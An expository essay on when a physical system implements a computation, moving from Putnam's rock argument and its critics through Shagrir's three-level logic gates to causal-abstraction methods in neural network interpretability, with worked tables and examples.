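When an automaton takes inputs, its next state can depend on the input as well as the current state. An automaton with two states and a binary input has four rules, one for each pair of state and input. A system unaffected by its inputs cannot satisfy all four unless, for each state, both inputs lead to the same next state. Putnam accepts that his theorem, as it stands, does not extend to automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock doesn't take in keystrokes or produce text. He argues instead that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour.

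This would still be a surprising result. Chalmers describes one machine that outputs 0 whatever it receives, and another that takes a number, calculates whether it is prime, and then outputs 0 either way. The two behave identically from the outside. If Putnam is right, the first machine also tests for primes, and a theory of mind that appeals to inner computation reduces to behaviourism, which appeals only to behaviour.

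As before, the simple version of the argument fails because it covers only the inputs the system actually received. We can fix this by adding a component to the lazy machine that keeps a list of its inputs. After three binary inputs, the list can be in any of eight states. Four of these contain an odd number of 1s, and we can call them "odd" and the rest "even". Adding a 1 to the list switches it between odd and even, while adding a 0 leaves its label unchanged. The machine now implements an automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd, although no part of it counts them.

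The same method works for every automaton with the same outward behaviour, because a complete list of inputs determines which state the automaton would be in. A dial provides physical states to match any automaton states that the inputs never lead to. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive and allows that a condition on which parts are causally relevant might avoid it. Otherwise, he accepts it for automata whose states have no parts.

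### Automata with parts

Chalmers's main answer uses automata whose state is a list of components, which he calls combinatorial state automata (CSAs). Each rule determines one component's next value from the components and inputs at the previous step, and each component must have its own physical region.

A CSA with ten components, each of which can be 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 overall states. For each state, a conditional about what would come next must be true. Adding a single binary input would double the number of conditionals to 2,048. Putnam's seven-minute rock example includes only six transitions.

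A clock and a dial can satisfy 1,024 conditionals as easily as four, so the number of conditionals alone is not an obstacle. The difficulty depends on how freely we can choose the mapping. For an automaton without parts, we can choose each of the 1,024 groups of physical states independently. For the CSA, we choose only 20 groups, two for each region, and these must make all 1,024 conditionals true. With 20 components, we would choose 40 groups to satisfy 1,048,576 conditionals.

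We don't have to check these one by one if the rules are local. Suppose each component depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Then eight conditionals per component, or 80 in all, cover every case, as long as they hold whatever states the other components are in. The eight-line column rule covered every sum on the adder in the same way.

A rock has no such regularity. If its left side were as it was at 12:01 and its right side as it was at 12:04, the rock would have to follow the CSA's rule for the corresponding combination of labels to implement the CSA. Nothing in Putnam's method makes this likely, since he chose the labels to fit combinations that did occur.

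Chalmers did find one kind of false implementation that passes. Every component records the input and the previous state of all the components, so different histories always lead to different states, and each state can have its own label. But in a system with three components, each record becomes about three times as long at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, and the system would soon become larger than the known universe.

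No real system behaves like this, but Chalmers thinks that an imaginary system that did should not count as an implementation, so his definition still lacks a condition. He leaves open what that condition should be, but it might require a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, or require the recorded details to be causally relevant.

### What makes two parts independent?

Sprevak argues that the move to CSAs does not block Putnam's argument. He encodes a list of components as a single number. For example, [1, 2, 1] becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the list. Every CSA therefore has a counterpart without parts, with the same states and transitions written in another notation. Chalmers makes a similar observation, which is why he insists on separate physical regions. His reply to Putnam therefore depends on what counts as a separate part of a physical system.

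According to Sprevak, the components of a computational state need not occupy separate physical regions. Radio signals of different frequencies can carry different components through the same space. Early computers stored data as pulses travelling along a tube of mercury and distinguished the pulses by their timing. A modern computer may move an item of data from one memory location to another during a computation.

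Sprevak also argues that requiring a CSA's components to occupy separate regions is not sufficient to rule out trivial implementations. Ten neighbouring regions inside a rock are each open systems, so by Putnam's theorem each implements any automaton we like. If we treat whatever crosses the borders between the regions as their inputs and outputs, the rock as a whole goes through the transitions of a CSA with ten components. He adds that the construction is not hard to modify so that the rock's transitions would also have held in other circumstances.

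This last step is doubtful. The construction works for a single run, but to satisfy the conditionals for all 1,024 combinations, each region would have to respond differently to every physical state of the others, even states that share a label, because the labels follow no physical pattern. Chalmers estimates that a system with this kind of sensitivity would grow without limit, assuming that recording more information takes more material. A region that could hold unlimited detail without growing would avoid this problem, but ordinary noise would make it unreliable.

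Sprevak is more convincing when he says that nobody has defined independence properly. Requiring the parts to occupy separate regions excludes some real computers, and a looser condition might allow the rock to qualify again. He prefers to define independent parts by what they represent. But many cognitive scientists hope to explain representation in terms of computation, and they could not then use representation to explain what computation is.

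In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith says his 2009 article examines arguments that a functional description of the mind either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. The article's new argument concerns a system's outer layer, such as sense organs and muscles, which converts outside events into inner ones and back. If a complex but mindless system were given a new outer layer that made it behave like a person, then by Putnam's method it would also have a person's inner organisation. But changing only the outer layer should not give a mindless system a mind, so functionalists seem forced to say that the system had one all along.

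Godfrey-Smith also disputes how strict the condition on parts can be. On a strict reading, every physical state with a given label must work in combination with every labelled state of the other parts. He objects that living things age. Nobody expects a brain to work with one region as it was in childhood and the rest as they are in old age, yet the brain may have implemented the same automaton throughout. But if we therefore let the groups of physical states that share a label change over time, Putnam's method can also use time-dependent groups.

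One could answer by applying the strict reading only over periods in which the system hardly ages. A brain region in its current state should still work with another region in its state from a few seconds earlier. Putnam's method gives no reason to expect this of the two sides of a rock. A trained neural network with fixed weights doesn't age at all, so it is fair to apply the strict reading to it.

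### Excluding unnatural groups

A simpler objection to the rock example is that its groups are unnatural. Nobody would group what a rock does at 12:00 with what it does at 12:02 unless they wanted to get the sequence ABABABA. But Chalmers does not think any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could rule out such groups, and Sprevak notes that legitimate physical states also cover a mixture of cases. For instance, many unconnected arrangements of particles have the same thermal energy.

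Memory chips also have mixed groups, since true cells and anti-cells store a 1 at opposite voltages. A ban on mixed groups would therefore exclude working computers. But the chip's wiring explains which voltage represents a 1 in each cell, even for bits that nobody has stored yet. The only reason for the rock's mixed groups is the sequence that the mapping had to produce.

Others have tried to specify more precisely which groups to favour. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) treats Putnam's theorem as a challenge for computing with unusual materials, and looks for an algorithm that identifies the automaton a given system "naturally implements". Another proposal, which Schweizer credits to Millhouse, ranks computational interpretations by their algorithmic simplicity. Such rankings avoid a sharp line between natural and unnatural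 groups, but they don't show that the best mapping is the only correct one.

### Where the computation takes place

On Putnam's method, a rock counts as multiplying 7,919 by 6,271 if we label its state at 12:00 with the question and its state at 12:01 with the answer, 49,660,049. But whoever writes the second label has to find the answer first, without using the rock. Users of a pocket calculator learn once what the ten digits look like, and can then use the same labels to read every product, including ones that nobody has worked out before.

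The computer scientist Scott Aaronson bases a reply on this difference. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess. They need a way to translate chess positions into states of the waterfall, and to translate later states back into moves. Aaronson requires the translation method to be too weak to play chess by itself. If the method could produce the moves equally well without the waterfall, the waterfall has contributed nothing.

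In *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, Manheim (2024) replaces the rock with a list of whole numbers. Any computation can be mapped onto the list by matching its first step to 1, its second step to 2, and so on. By Putnam's standard, the list has then implemented the computation, although the list would be the same for any other computation. Manheim concludes that the computation took place wherever someone worked out the mapping.

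He adds that a mapping for arbitrary computations would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can do this for every program. But this objection does not apply to Putnam's theorem, which concerns finite automata. Anyone can work out the whole future of a finite automaton without inputs from its table of rules.

Readers of Manheim's post raised the better objection that a mapping is an abstract function that exists whether or not anyone has worked it out. Brains presumably computed things long before anyone tried to map them, so the work of writing down a mapping cannot determine where the computation is. In the discussion, Manheim granted that "refuting" may have been too strong a word, given the larger claim that nobody can tell what is computing and what isn't.

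The complexity reply therefore works better as a test of whether a physical system does any of the computing than as a definition of implementation. The test is much more informative about multiplication in general than about a device with two states, because complexity theory mostly describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. It also requires deciding how powerful a translation may be. Interpretability researchers face the same decision, since a theorem about neural networks shows that, under certain assumptions, unrestricted mappings fit any network to any algorithm.

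### Accepting the bucket of water

Schweizer thinks that most of these repairs are unnecessary. He keeps what he calls the simple mapping account, on which a system implements a computation whenever some mapping matches its actual states to the computation's states and transitions. He accepts that, on this account, a bucket of water implements whatever program the human mind turns out to run. But he denies that implementing the right program is enough for having a mind, so he doesn't have to conclude that the bucket has one.

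Schweizer points out that other sciences manage without such a premise. Geologists have no simple sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain. Electrical engineers design computers without worrying that a bucket might implement the same circuits. Cognitive scientists start from abilities that need explaining, such as using language or planning ahead, and a bucket has no such abilities. Schweizer would grant that the bucket still implements the program, but he would see no problem in that.

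On his view, a useful computational theory of the brain must still meet strict conditions. Its inputs and outputs must be real ones, such as sentences in a conversation, and its steps must follow the causal path from input to output. If the program goes into a certain state next, the brain should go into the corresponding neural state next, and researchers can test whether it does.

By this standard, some well-known examples of computation in the brain are incomplete. Neuroscientists say that one circuit integrates eye-velocity signals to produce a code for eye position. Schweizer objects that such accounts give the function without the algorithm. They describe no steps between input and output, so there is nothing to map onto the brain's intermediate states. They therefore fail even the simple mapping account, which its critics consider far too easy to satisfy.

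Chalmers makes causal structure part of the definition of implementation, while Schweizer makes it a condition on a good explanation. In practice, both would ask a researcher for much the same evidence, but they would interpret it differently. Chalmers would conclude that the system objectively implements the computation, while Schweizer would conclude that one of many available descriptions is useful for a particular purpose. Schweizer sees no reason to believe that only one description of the brain would meet all the conditions.

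## When do several reasonable mappings fit one device, and what could decide between them?

Some electronic devices fit two or more mappings that an engineer could readily use, unlike the rock, the wall and the bucket of water, which compute only under mappings that nobody would use. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, calls this simultaneous implementation, and his examples are devices with three voltage levels.

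### A device with three levels

Shagrir's main example is a device with two input wires and one output wire. The voltage on each wire is low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

To describe the device in 0s and 1s, we have to group the middle voltages with either the low ones or the high ones. Let low be 0 and high be 1 throughout. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six cases cover all nine combinations:

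| Input levels | Output level | If middle counts as 1 | If middle counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle, middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| middle, high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If middle counts as 1, the device is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. If middle counts as 0, it is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

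Only these two of the 27 possible groupings satisfy the commuting condition. There are 27 because each of the three wires has three levels, which can be sorted into two groups in three ways. Grouping low with high fails, for example, because two inputs from that group sometimes produce a middle output and sometimes don't. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir mention this grouping as a theoretical option for a similar device, but it fails there for the same reason.

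Shagrir's second gate has a high output if exactly one input is high, a low output if both are low, and a middle output otherwise. If middle counts as 1, this is another OR gate. If middle counts as 0, it is an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Connecting both gates to the same two input wires makes a machine that adds two one-bit numbers when middle counts as 0. The AND gate gives the left digit of the sum and the XOR gate gives the right digit, so 1 and 1 produce 10. When middle counts as 1, the same machine is a pair of OR gates, and 1 and 1 produce 11. Each description has two gates, so neither is a simplified version of the other. Shagrir points out that the same method works for machines with any number of gates.

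### Counting the labels

Labels cause a similar problem even when the grouping is not in doubt. Take an ordinary AND gate with two voltage levels, and decide separately for each wire whether high means 1 or 0. This gives eight labellings. The table shows what happens to an AND gate and to an XOR gate when we swap the usual labels on some of the wires:

| Wires with swapped labels | AND gate: outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Name or description | XOR gate |
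|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 1 | AND | XOR |
| Input 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Only the second input is 1 | XNOR |
| Input 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | Only the first input is 1 | XNOR |
| Both inputs | 1, 0, 0, 0 | NOR (neither) | XOR |
| Output | 1, 1, 1, 0 | NAND (not both) | XNOR |
| Output and input 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | Anything except the second input alone | XOR |
| Output and input 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Anything except the first input alone | XOR |
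| All three | 0, 1, 1, 1 | OR | XNOR |

Depending on which wires have their 0 and 1 labels swapped, the AND gate yields eight functions, half of the sixteen possible with two binary inputs. The XOR gate yields only two, XOR and XNOR, the second of which outputs 1 when the inputs match. XOR depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd, so swapping the labels on one wire reverses every output, and swapping them on a second wire restores the original outputs.

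Labelling each wire separately has a precedent in memory chips that mix conventions by using both true cells and anti-cells. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, mostly consider a stricter case, in which all the wires share one convention. An AND gate can then be only AND or OR, which logicians call duals because swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns one into the other. They trace an example of this to the engineer Ralph Slutz, who gave it in about 1950.

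Some functions are their own duals, so a swap on every wire leaves them unchanged. One is NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The adder's column rule is another example, which is why it survived when we swapped all the labels. Fresco and colleagues show that self-dual functions become rarer as the number of inputs, n, increases. Their share of all the functions with n binary inputs is

2^(2^(n−1)) / 2^(2^n)

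This is one in four for two inputs and one in 65,536 for five. So we can't expect the ambiguity to go away in larger devices, though the formula counts all functions equally and engineers don't choose functions at random.

The three-level device allows a choice of both grouping and labelling. Two groupings with eight labellings each make sixteen mappings, which produce each of the eight functions in the AND column twice.

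### What the rival descriptions have in common

Both groupings of the three-level device pass Chalmers's tests. They cover all nine combinations of inputs, including any that never occur. The input voltages reliably cause the output, and each wire has its own physical location. Suppose both inputs are low and someone forces one of them up to middle. Under the OR grouping, the output should change from 0 to 1, while under the AND grouping it should stay at 0. The output goes from low to middle, so both predictions are correct.

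Shagrir accepts, as Chalmers would, that the device implements both gates, so he does not blame the theory of implementation. He asks which gate we should mention when we say what the device computes. Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish "functional" indeterminacy, which concerns the grouping, from "interpretative" indeterminacy, which concerns the labels. The distinction matters because several of the proposed answers settle the grouping but not the labels.

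### Does content decide?

Suppose the three-level device is part of a sensor that sorts fruit. If middle and high outputs both represent oranges and a low output represents apples, the OR description explains how the sensor sorts. If we move the sensor to a place where low and middle outputs both represent apples, we need the AND description, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

Shagrir generalises from cases like this. A system may implement several automata, but when we classify it as a computer we often count only one of them, and which one can vary with the context. The voltages can't determine the choice, because all the automata share them, so Shagrir concludes that it depends at least partly on content, meaning what the states represent. Sprevak and the philosopher Michael Rescorla have given versions of the same argument, although Papayannopoulos and colleagues also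 cite Rescorla for the view that scientists' explanatory aims determine the choice.

Shagrir groups states by whether they have the same content, whatever that content is. If the outputs came to represent colours instead of fruit, but middle and high still both represented the same one, the computation on his view would be the same.

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a recent commentary, Shagrir applies the idea to labels as well. He describes two ways to connect a gate with two voltage levels to pressure sensors and a mechanical arm. In the first, a high input means pressure on one side of the arm's grip, and a high output means pressure on the left, the right or both, so we interpret the gate as OR. In the second, low voltages mean pressure, and a low output means pressure on both sides, so we interpret the same gate as AND.

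This example is less convincing. In the first arrangement, the output is low when there is no pressure on the left and no pressure on the right. That is an AND of two absences, and the voltages still have the contents Shagrir gave them. To get OR, we also need to count pressure as 1 and its absence as 0. That convention is natural, but content alone doesn't supply it.

The best-known objection to the semantic view is that computation can't explain representation if it depends on representation. Sprevak's definition of independent parts faced the same circularity. Shagrir replies that a theory can still be naturalistic (that is, it can explain the mind in non-mental terms) as long as it also explains content in non-mental terms. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that an appeal to computation provides that explanation automatically.

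The reply removes the contradiction, but it also means we have to know something about what an unfamiliar system represents before we can say what it computes. Researchers often want to start with what a system computes and use that to infer what it represents.

### The mechanism and its surroundings

On the mechanistic view, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process certain states according to a rule. Defenders of this view try to choose between competing descriptions of a device without appealing to what its states represent.

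In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst replies to both Sprevak and Shagrir. According to Shagrir, Dewhurst thinks we don't have to choose between AND and OR, because the table of low, middle and high voltages already describes the computation. On this view, calling the device an AND gate makes a further claim about it, but not about which computation it performs.

Fresco and colleagues object that this ties computation too closely to voltage. On this view, an AND gate that works between 0 and 10 volts would compute something different from one that works between 50 and 100 volts, and neither would compute the same thing as a hydraulic AND gate.

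The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this problem by replacing the three voltages with the letters A, B and C. Any device with the same pattern of letters performs the same computation, even if it uses water instead of electricity. But a three-level gate still never performs the same computation as a two-level gate.

Shagrir finds this hard to accept. A factory might have sensors that all work as AND gates, and somebody might later discover that a few of them also have a middle level. Shagrir thinks we would still say that all the sensors perform the same computation. Coelho Mollo thinks we should not, because a device with three levels can carry out more functions.

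Coelho Mollo's answer reasonably describes what a device can do, but it makes explanation awkward. Shagrir's two-gate machine adds because it has an AND gate and an XOR gate, and a machine whose gates have only two levels adds for the same reason. The full three-level table hides what the two machines have in common. There may also be no natural place to stop dividing voltages into levels, because closer study might show that the device responds differently to voltages below 1 volt and those above 1.5 volts. Dewhurst acknowledges that his argument could imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent, and says he is unsure how best to respond.

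Gualtiero Piccinini, who developed the mechanistic view in most detail, agrees with Shagrir that something outside the device determines which mapping applies. He thinks it is the device's function in a larger mechanism. Suppose the output goes to an arm that moves when the output is high and stays still when it is low or middle. Then we should group low with middle and call the device an AND gate, whatever its states represent.

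Shagrir replies that the arm may have three levels too. If a middle output moves the arm slightly, we have to decide whether a slight movement counts as moving. We could extend the system to include whether the arm reaches an apple, but a slight movement might reach small apples. Each further extension could raise the same question.

But whether the regress continues depends on the device. If the next component is a switch that responds only to voltages above 6.5 volts, low and middle outputs have the same effects from that point on, including on the arm. The AND grouping then has a physical basis that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Piccinini's answer works for systems that contain a component like this, but it doesn't settle the labels, because the arm moves in the same way whether we call the high output 1 or 0.

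Shagrir also describes a case in which content and function favor different descriptions. Middle and high outputs both represent oranges, but only high outputs move the arm. He argues that we need the OR description to explain how the device tells oranges from apples, and that content therefore determines which description is right. But he allows that the AND description might explain the movement. The case seems mainly to show that the right description depends on what we want to explain.

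### Users, designers and scientists

Some philosophers accept that conclusion. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call them pragmatists and include Egan (2012) among them. Pragmatists hold that scientists' explanatory aims determine which computation is relevant. Schweizer's related "normative mapping account" (2019) treats an abstract computation as a standard that people hold a physical device to.

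The voltage standard determines what counts as a fault. Suppose an engineer makes everything between 3 and 7 volts a forbidden zone, like the one in the MIT lecture. If the three-level device then receives one low input and one high input, both valid, it produces a middle output, which is invalid. By this standard the device is faulty, and is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate. Another engineer could install the same device as an AND gate and find no fault, and nothing inside the device determines which engineer is right.

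Standards of this kind need not be a matter of opinion. Coelho Mollo points out that a laptop's function may depend on its designers and users, but an outside observer still can't choose what the laptop computes. The designer can also settle the labels by writing them in the manual.

This works well for artefacts, but for brains there is "no Designer to interview, no blueprint to consult", as Daniel Dennett wrote in 1978 (quoted by Fresco and colleagues). That leaves the scientists' aims to decide between mappings, so two scientists with different aims could describe the same neurons differently and both be right. Schweizer could accept this because he judges computational descriptions by their usefulness, but it will be harder to accept for people who think that neuroscientists discover which computation a brain region performs.

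Egan's position is difficult because she wants computational structures to be real. In her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she calls them "as real as written texts, maps and so on". She dismisses strange interpretations because they explain nothing.

Shagrir answers that the same gate can be connected to the arm in two arrangements, and that OR explains the arm's movement in one while AND explains it in the other. If something outside the gate has to determine which interpretation applies, he asks, why is mathematical content, such as the truth values 0 and 1, part of the theory while everyday content is only a gloss? Egan could perhaps reply that the two arrangements are physically different systems, and that the wiring determines which interpretation applies, independently of any scientist. This would preserve her realism, but it would bring her close to Piccinini's view.

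### Several computations at once

An isolated AND gate is equally an OR gate, and Fresco and colleagues don't think this kind of ambiguity needs a solution. They think a table of physical inputs and outputs is a scientific hypothesis, which can be wrong, but that once we have the right table, there may be no further fact about which of several functions the device computes.

They do think that an explanation requires an extra step. If a scientist says an animal behaves as it does because some neurons compute one function, and the neurons could equally be computing another, the scientist has to give a reason for preferring the first. Saying only that the neurons compute "either AND or OR" would end the investigation too soon.

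Their main example is a neuron in the locust's visual system that helps the insect escape from approaching objects. It receives one signal related to the object's angular size and another related to its angular speed, which combine where the neuron's branches meet. This junction adds its inputs if we label the voltages there in one way, but multiplies them if we treat the voltages as logarithms, just as the two-bit adder multiplied when its strings stood for powers of two.

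The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues found evidence for multiplication. Simple sums of size and speed didn't fit the neuron's firing rates. They also found that the branches carrying the speed signal compress it roughly logarithmically before it reaches the junction, and that a region after the junction approximately reverses the compression. The surrounding structures therefore use the junction as a multiplier.

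Fresco and colleagues argue that the junction itself remains indeterminate. Another set of surrounding structures could use it for addition, perhaps even at the same time. They speculate that brains may save resources by reusing neurons this way, but they do not claim to have evidence for it.

In a note, they raise an objection they attribute to Shagrir, that the surrounding structures may be indeterminate too. They reply that this need not happen, because the structures may not be computing anything, for example, or the whole system may be self-dual. In the remaining cases, they allow that scientists may only be able to make relative claims, such as that the junction multiplies if the surrounding structures compute logarithms and exponentials. Such claims can still be informative, and they may be all that most explanations need.

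Pluralism also changes what we can conclude from the more than twenty years of experiments by Gabbiani's group on this locust neuron. If the junction was always both an adder and a multiplier, the experiments showed which of its computations the locust uses, rather than what the junction computes. Most of the scientific interest then lies in how the junction relates to the rest of the neuron, which Piccinini would also have told us to study.

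### An observer-independent structure

Ma and Kanai (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that if consciousness depends on computation, the computation must belong to the system itself and not to an observer's description of it.

Two proposed criteria could help decide between mappings. First, a computational property must stay the same when we rename the system's states or variables without changing its dynamics. Second, the system's variables must constrain one another, and this organisation must show up in how the system responds to interventions. A table of stored answers fails the second criterion even if all its answers are correct.

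Ma and Kanai then divide the description of a system into three tiers. The first is labels, which they concede depend on the observer. The second is the scientists' choice of a boundary, a set of variables and a set of possible interventions. Experiments can show that they chose badly. The third is the level of detail, which the system's own dynamics determine.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give a mathematical version. Let b_x(w) be the output that a system produces if it starts in state x and receives the sequence of inputs w. Two states x and y are equivalent when

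b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every possible sequence w

If we merge all the equivalent states that the system can reach, we get what Kanai and Ma call its canonical functional structure. Any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure, apart from the names of the states. But we have to specify the inputs and outputs first.

The three-level device shows how much depends on this. Let the state of the device be the output level it last produced, and let it receive a new pair of inputs at each step. The result depends on how finely we read the output:

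| How we read the output | States that merge | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle or high | None | The full three-level table |
| Above or below 6.5 volts | Low and middle | AND |
| Above or below 3.5 volts | Middle and high | OR |

In the last two rows, we also treat input levels as the same if they always have the same effect. Each way of reading the output leads to one definite structure, as Kanai and Ma claim, but their method doesn't determine how to read the output.

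The first criterion makes labels irrelevant. AND becomes OR if we rename the states, so the difference between them is not a property of the system. If we can rename the states of each wire separately, all eight functions in the AND column of the earlier table have the same structure. The two groupings of the three-level device therefore have the same abstract structure but realise it with different voltages.

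Shagrir's second gate is a harder test because its structure depends on how its physical states are grouped. One grouping makes it an XOR gate and the other an OR gate, and no renaming turns XOR into OR.

Ma and Kanai suggest that a measure such as effective information could select the level of detail. Roughly, this is the amount that we learn about a system's next state from an intervention on its present one. For a gate without noise, we can set every combination of inputs equally often and calculate the entropy of the outputs, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each output. The first device has nine combinations of inputs. One gives a high output, one gives a low output and seven give a middle output, which comes to about 0.99 bits. The other values follow in the same way:

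| Description | First device | Second device |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.99 bits | 1.39 bits |
| Two levels, middle as 0 | 0.81 bits (AND) | 1 bit (XOR) |
| Two levels, middle as 1 | 0.81 bits (OR) | 0.81 bits (OR) |

Effective information selects the three-level description for both devices, and nobody has to consult a user or decide what the voltages represent. But this is also Coelho Mollo's answer, and it has the same disadvantage, which is that a three-level sensor that works as an AND gate would not have the same computational structure as an ordinary AND gate. If we allow only two levels, the measure ranks XOR above OR for the second device but scores AND and OR equally for the first.

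Ma and Kanai accept that different measures can select different levels of detail, and that the choice of measure depends on what one thinks consciousness is. They also say that the third tier is independent of the observer only once the second is in place. They defend their view by arguing that a bad choice at the second tier leads to false predictions about interventions. Of the 27 ways to group the first device's voltages, 25 lead to such predictions and two do not.

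Kanai and Ma also want to include measurements and interventions inside the system, because the canonical structure doesn't distinguish a lookup table from any other mechanism with the same input-output behaviour. But extra measurements can only separate states that we had merged, so they can't turn the three-level table, whose outputs already distinguish low from middle, into the AND gate. That requires something that treats low and middle as the same, such as a switch that responds only above 6.5 volts or a person who doesn't care about the difference.

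## How do interpretability researchers map activations onto an algorithm?

A trained network comes with no documentation of what its activations represent, but researchers can overwrite any activation and observe the effect on the output. The theory of causal abstraction uses these interventions to test a mapping from activations to an algorithm's variables. A mapping passes if changes to the activations always have effects that match those of the corresponding changes to the variables.

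### Two causal models and an equation

Geiger and colleagues describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model has a set of variables. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables.

Their example is a task that psychologists use to test children and animals for abstract thought. It presents two pairs of objects. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. For example, two matching shapes and two matching faces should get a yes. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons and other primates haven't shown that they can.

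The logic circuit from the first section solves the task. Its inputs are A₁ to A₄. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄, and the answer, C, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. We run the model by filling in the values from the inputs onwards, and we intervene on a variable by replacing its mechanism with a constant.

Write L for the network and H for the algorithm. The state mapping τ takes a complete set of network values to a complete set of values for the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω, takes interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers, the two maps must satisfy

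τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, while on the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. This is the commuting condition with interventions added. Like Chalmers's definition of implementation, it covers runs that would never happen without an intervention.

### Merging units into variables

The simplest way to satisfy the equation is a constructive abstraction. We assign each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, with no unit in two groups, and a function that maps the group's activations to the variable's values. These choices determine both τ and ω.

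*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proves that every mapping of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. We have been calling the third operation grouping. The paper connects it to an example from the philosophy of causation, in which a trainer has taught a bird to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. It is better to merge the shades and say that red caused the peck.

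### The small network, step by step

The first section described only the first layer of the small ReLU network. The full network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, y. Let a be the sum of the first pair of activations, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, and let b be the same sum for x₃ and x₄. The second hidden layer contains ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so

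y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The mapping ignores the second hidden layer. As before, a pair of units in the first hidden layer maps to 1 when its two activations are equal, which gives B₁ for the first pair and B₂ for the second. The output maps to C = 1 if y is zero and to C = 0 if y is positive. Here are two inputs:

| | Input (1, 0, 1, 1) | Input (1, 0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
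| a and b | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Weighted sum | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 |
| Output y | 0.01 | 0 |
| B₁, B₂ and C under the mapping | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

Both answers are right. In the first input one pair differs and the other matches, and in the second both pairs differ. Geiger and colleagues print the last two output weights as +0.99, but this must be a mistake. With plus signs, the second input would give 1.98, which maps to "no".

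Now we try an interchange intervention. The network processes the base input, (1, 0, 1, 1), and the replacement values come from the source input, (0, 0, 1, 0). In the source run, the first pair of units holds (0, 0). We copy these values into the base run, so a becomes 0 while b stays at 0, and y is 0. Under the mapping, this means yes. In the algorithm, the matching intervention takes B₁ = 1 from the source and keeps B₂ = 1 from the base, so C = 1, which also means yes.

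Neither input produces a yes by itself, because each has exactly one matching pair. The network outputs yes only when we combine the first half of one run with the second half of the other, as the algorithm predicts. The swap gives the predicted output for all 256 choices of base and source from the sixteen possible inputs, because the later layers depend only on a and b.

The mapping would fail for some other interventions. Suppose the last two inputs match and we set both units in the first pair to 1. The two activations are equal, so under the mapping the first pair of inputs matches and the algorithm should output yes. But a is now 2, so y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no. No input could have put the units in this state, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. The formal theory avoids the problem by leaving the mapping undefined for activations that no input produces, much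 as engineers leave the forbidden zone of voltages unlabeled.

As with logic gates, the equation also doesn't determine the labels of B₁ and B₂, because C depends only on whether the two are equal.

### Recarving the activations first

Trained networks are seldom so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how a mapping to whole units can fail even when there are only two of them. Their example network computes AND. It takes two inputs, p and q, and its hidden layer rotates the point (p, q) by 20° around the origin. The output is the sum of the two hidden activations minus 1.8, and a positive output means "true":

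| p, q | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1.80 |
| 0, 1 | −0.34, 0.94 | −1.20 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.34 | −0.52 |
| 1, 1 | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 |

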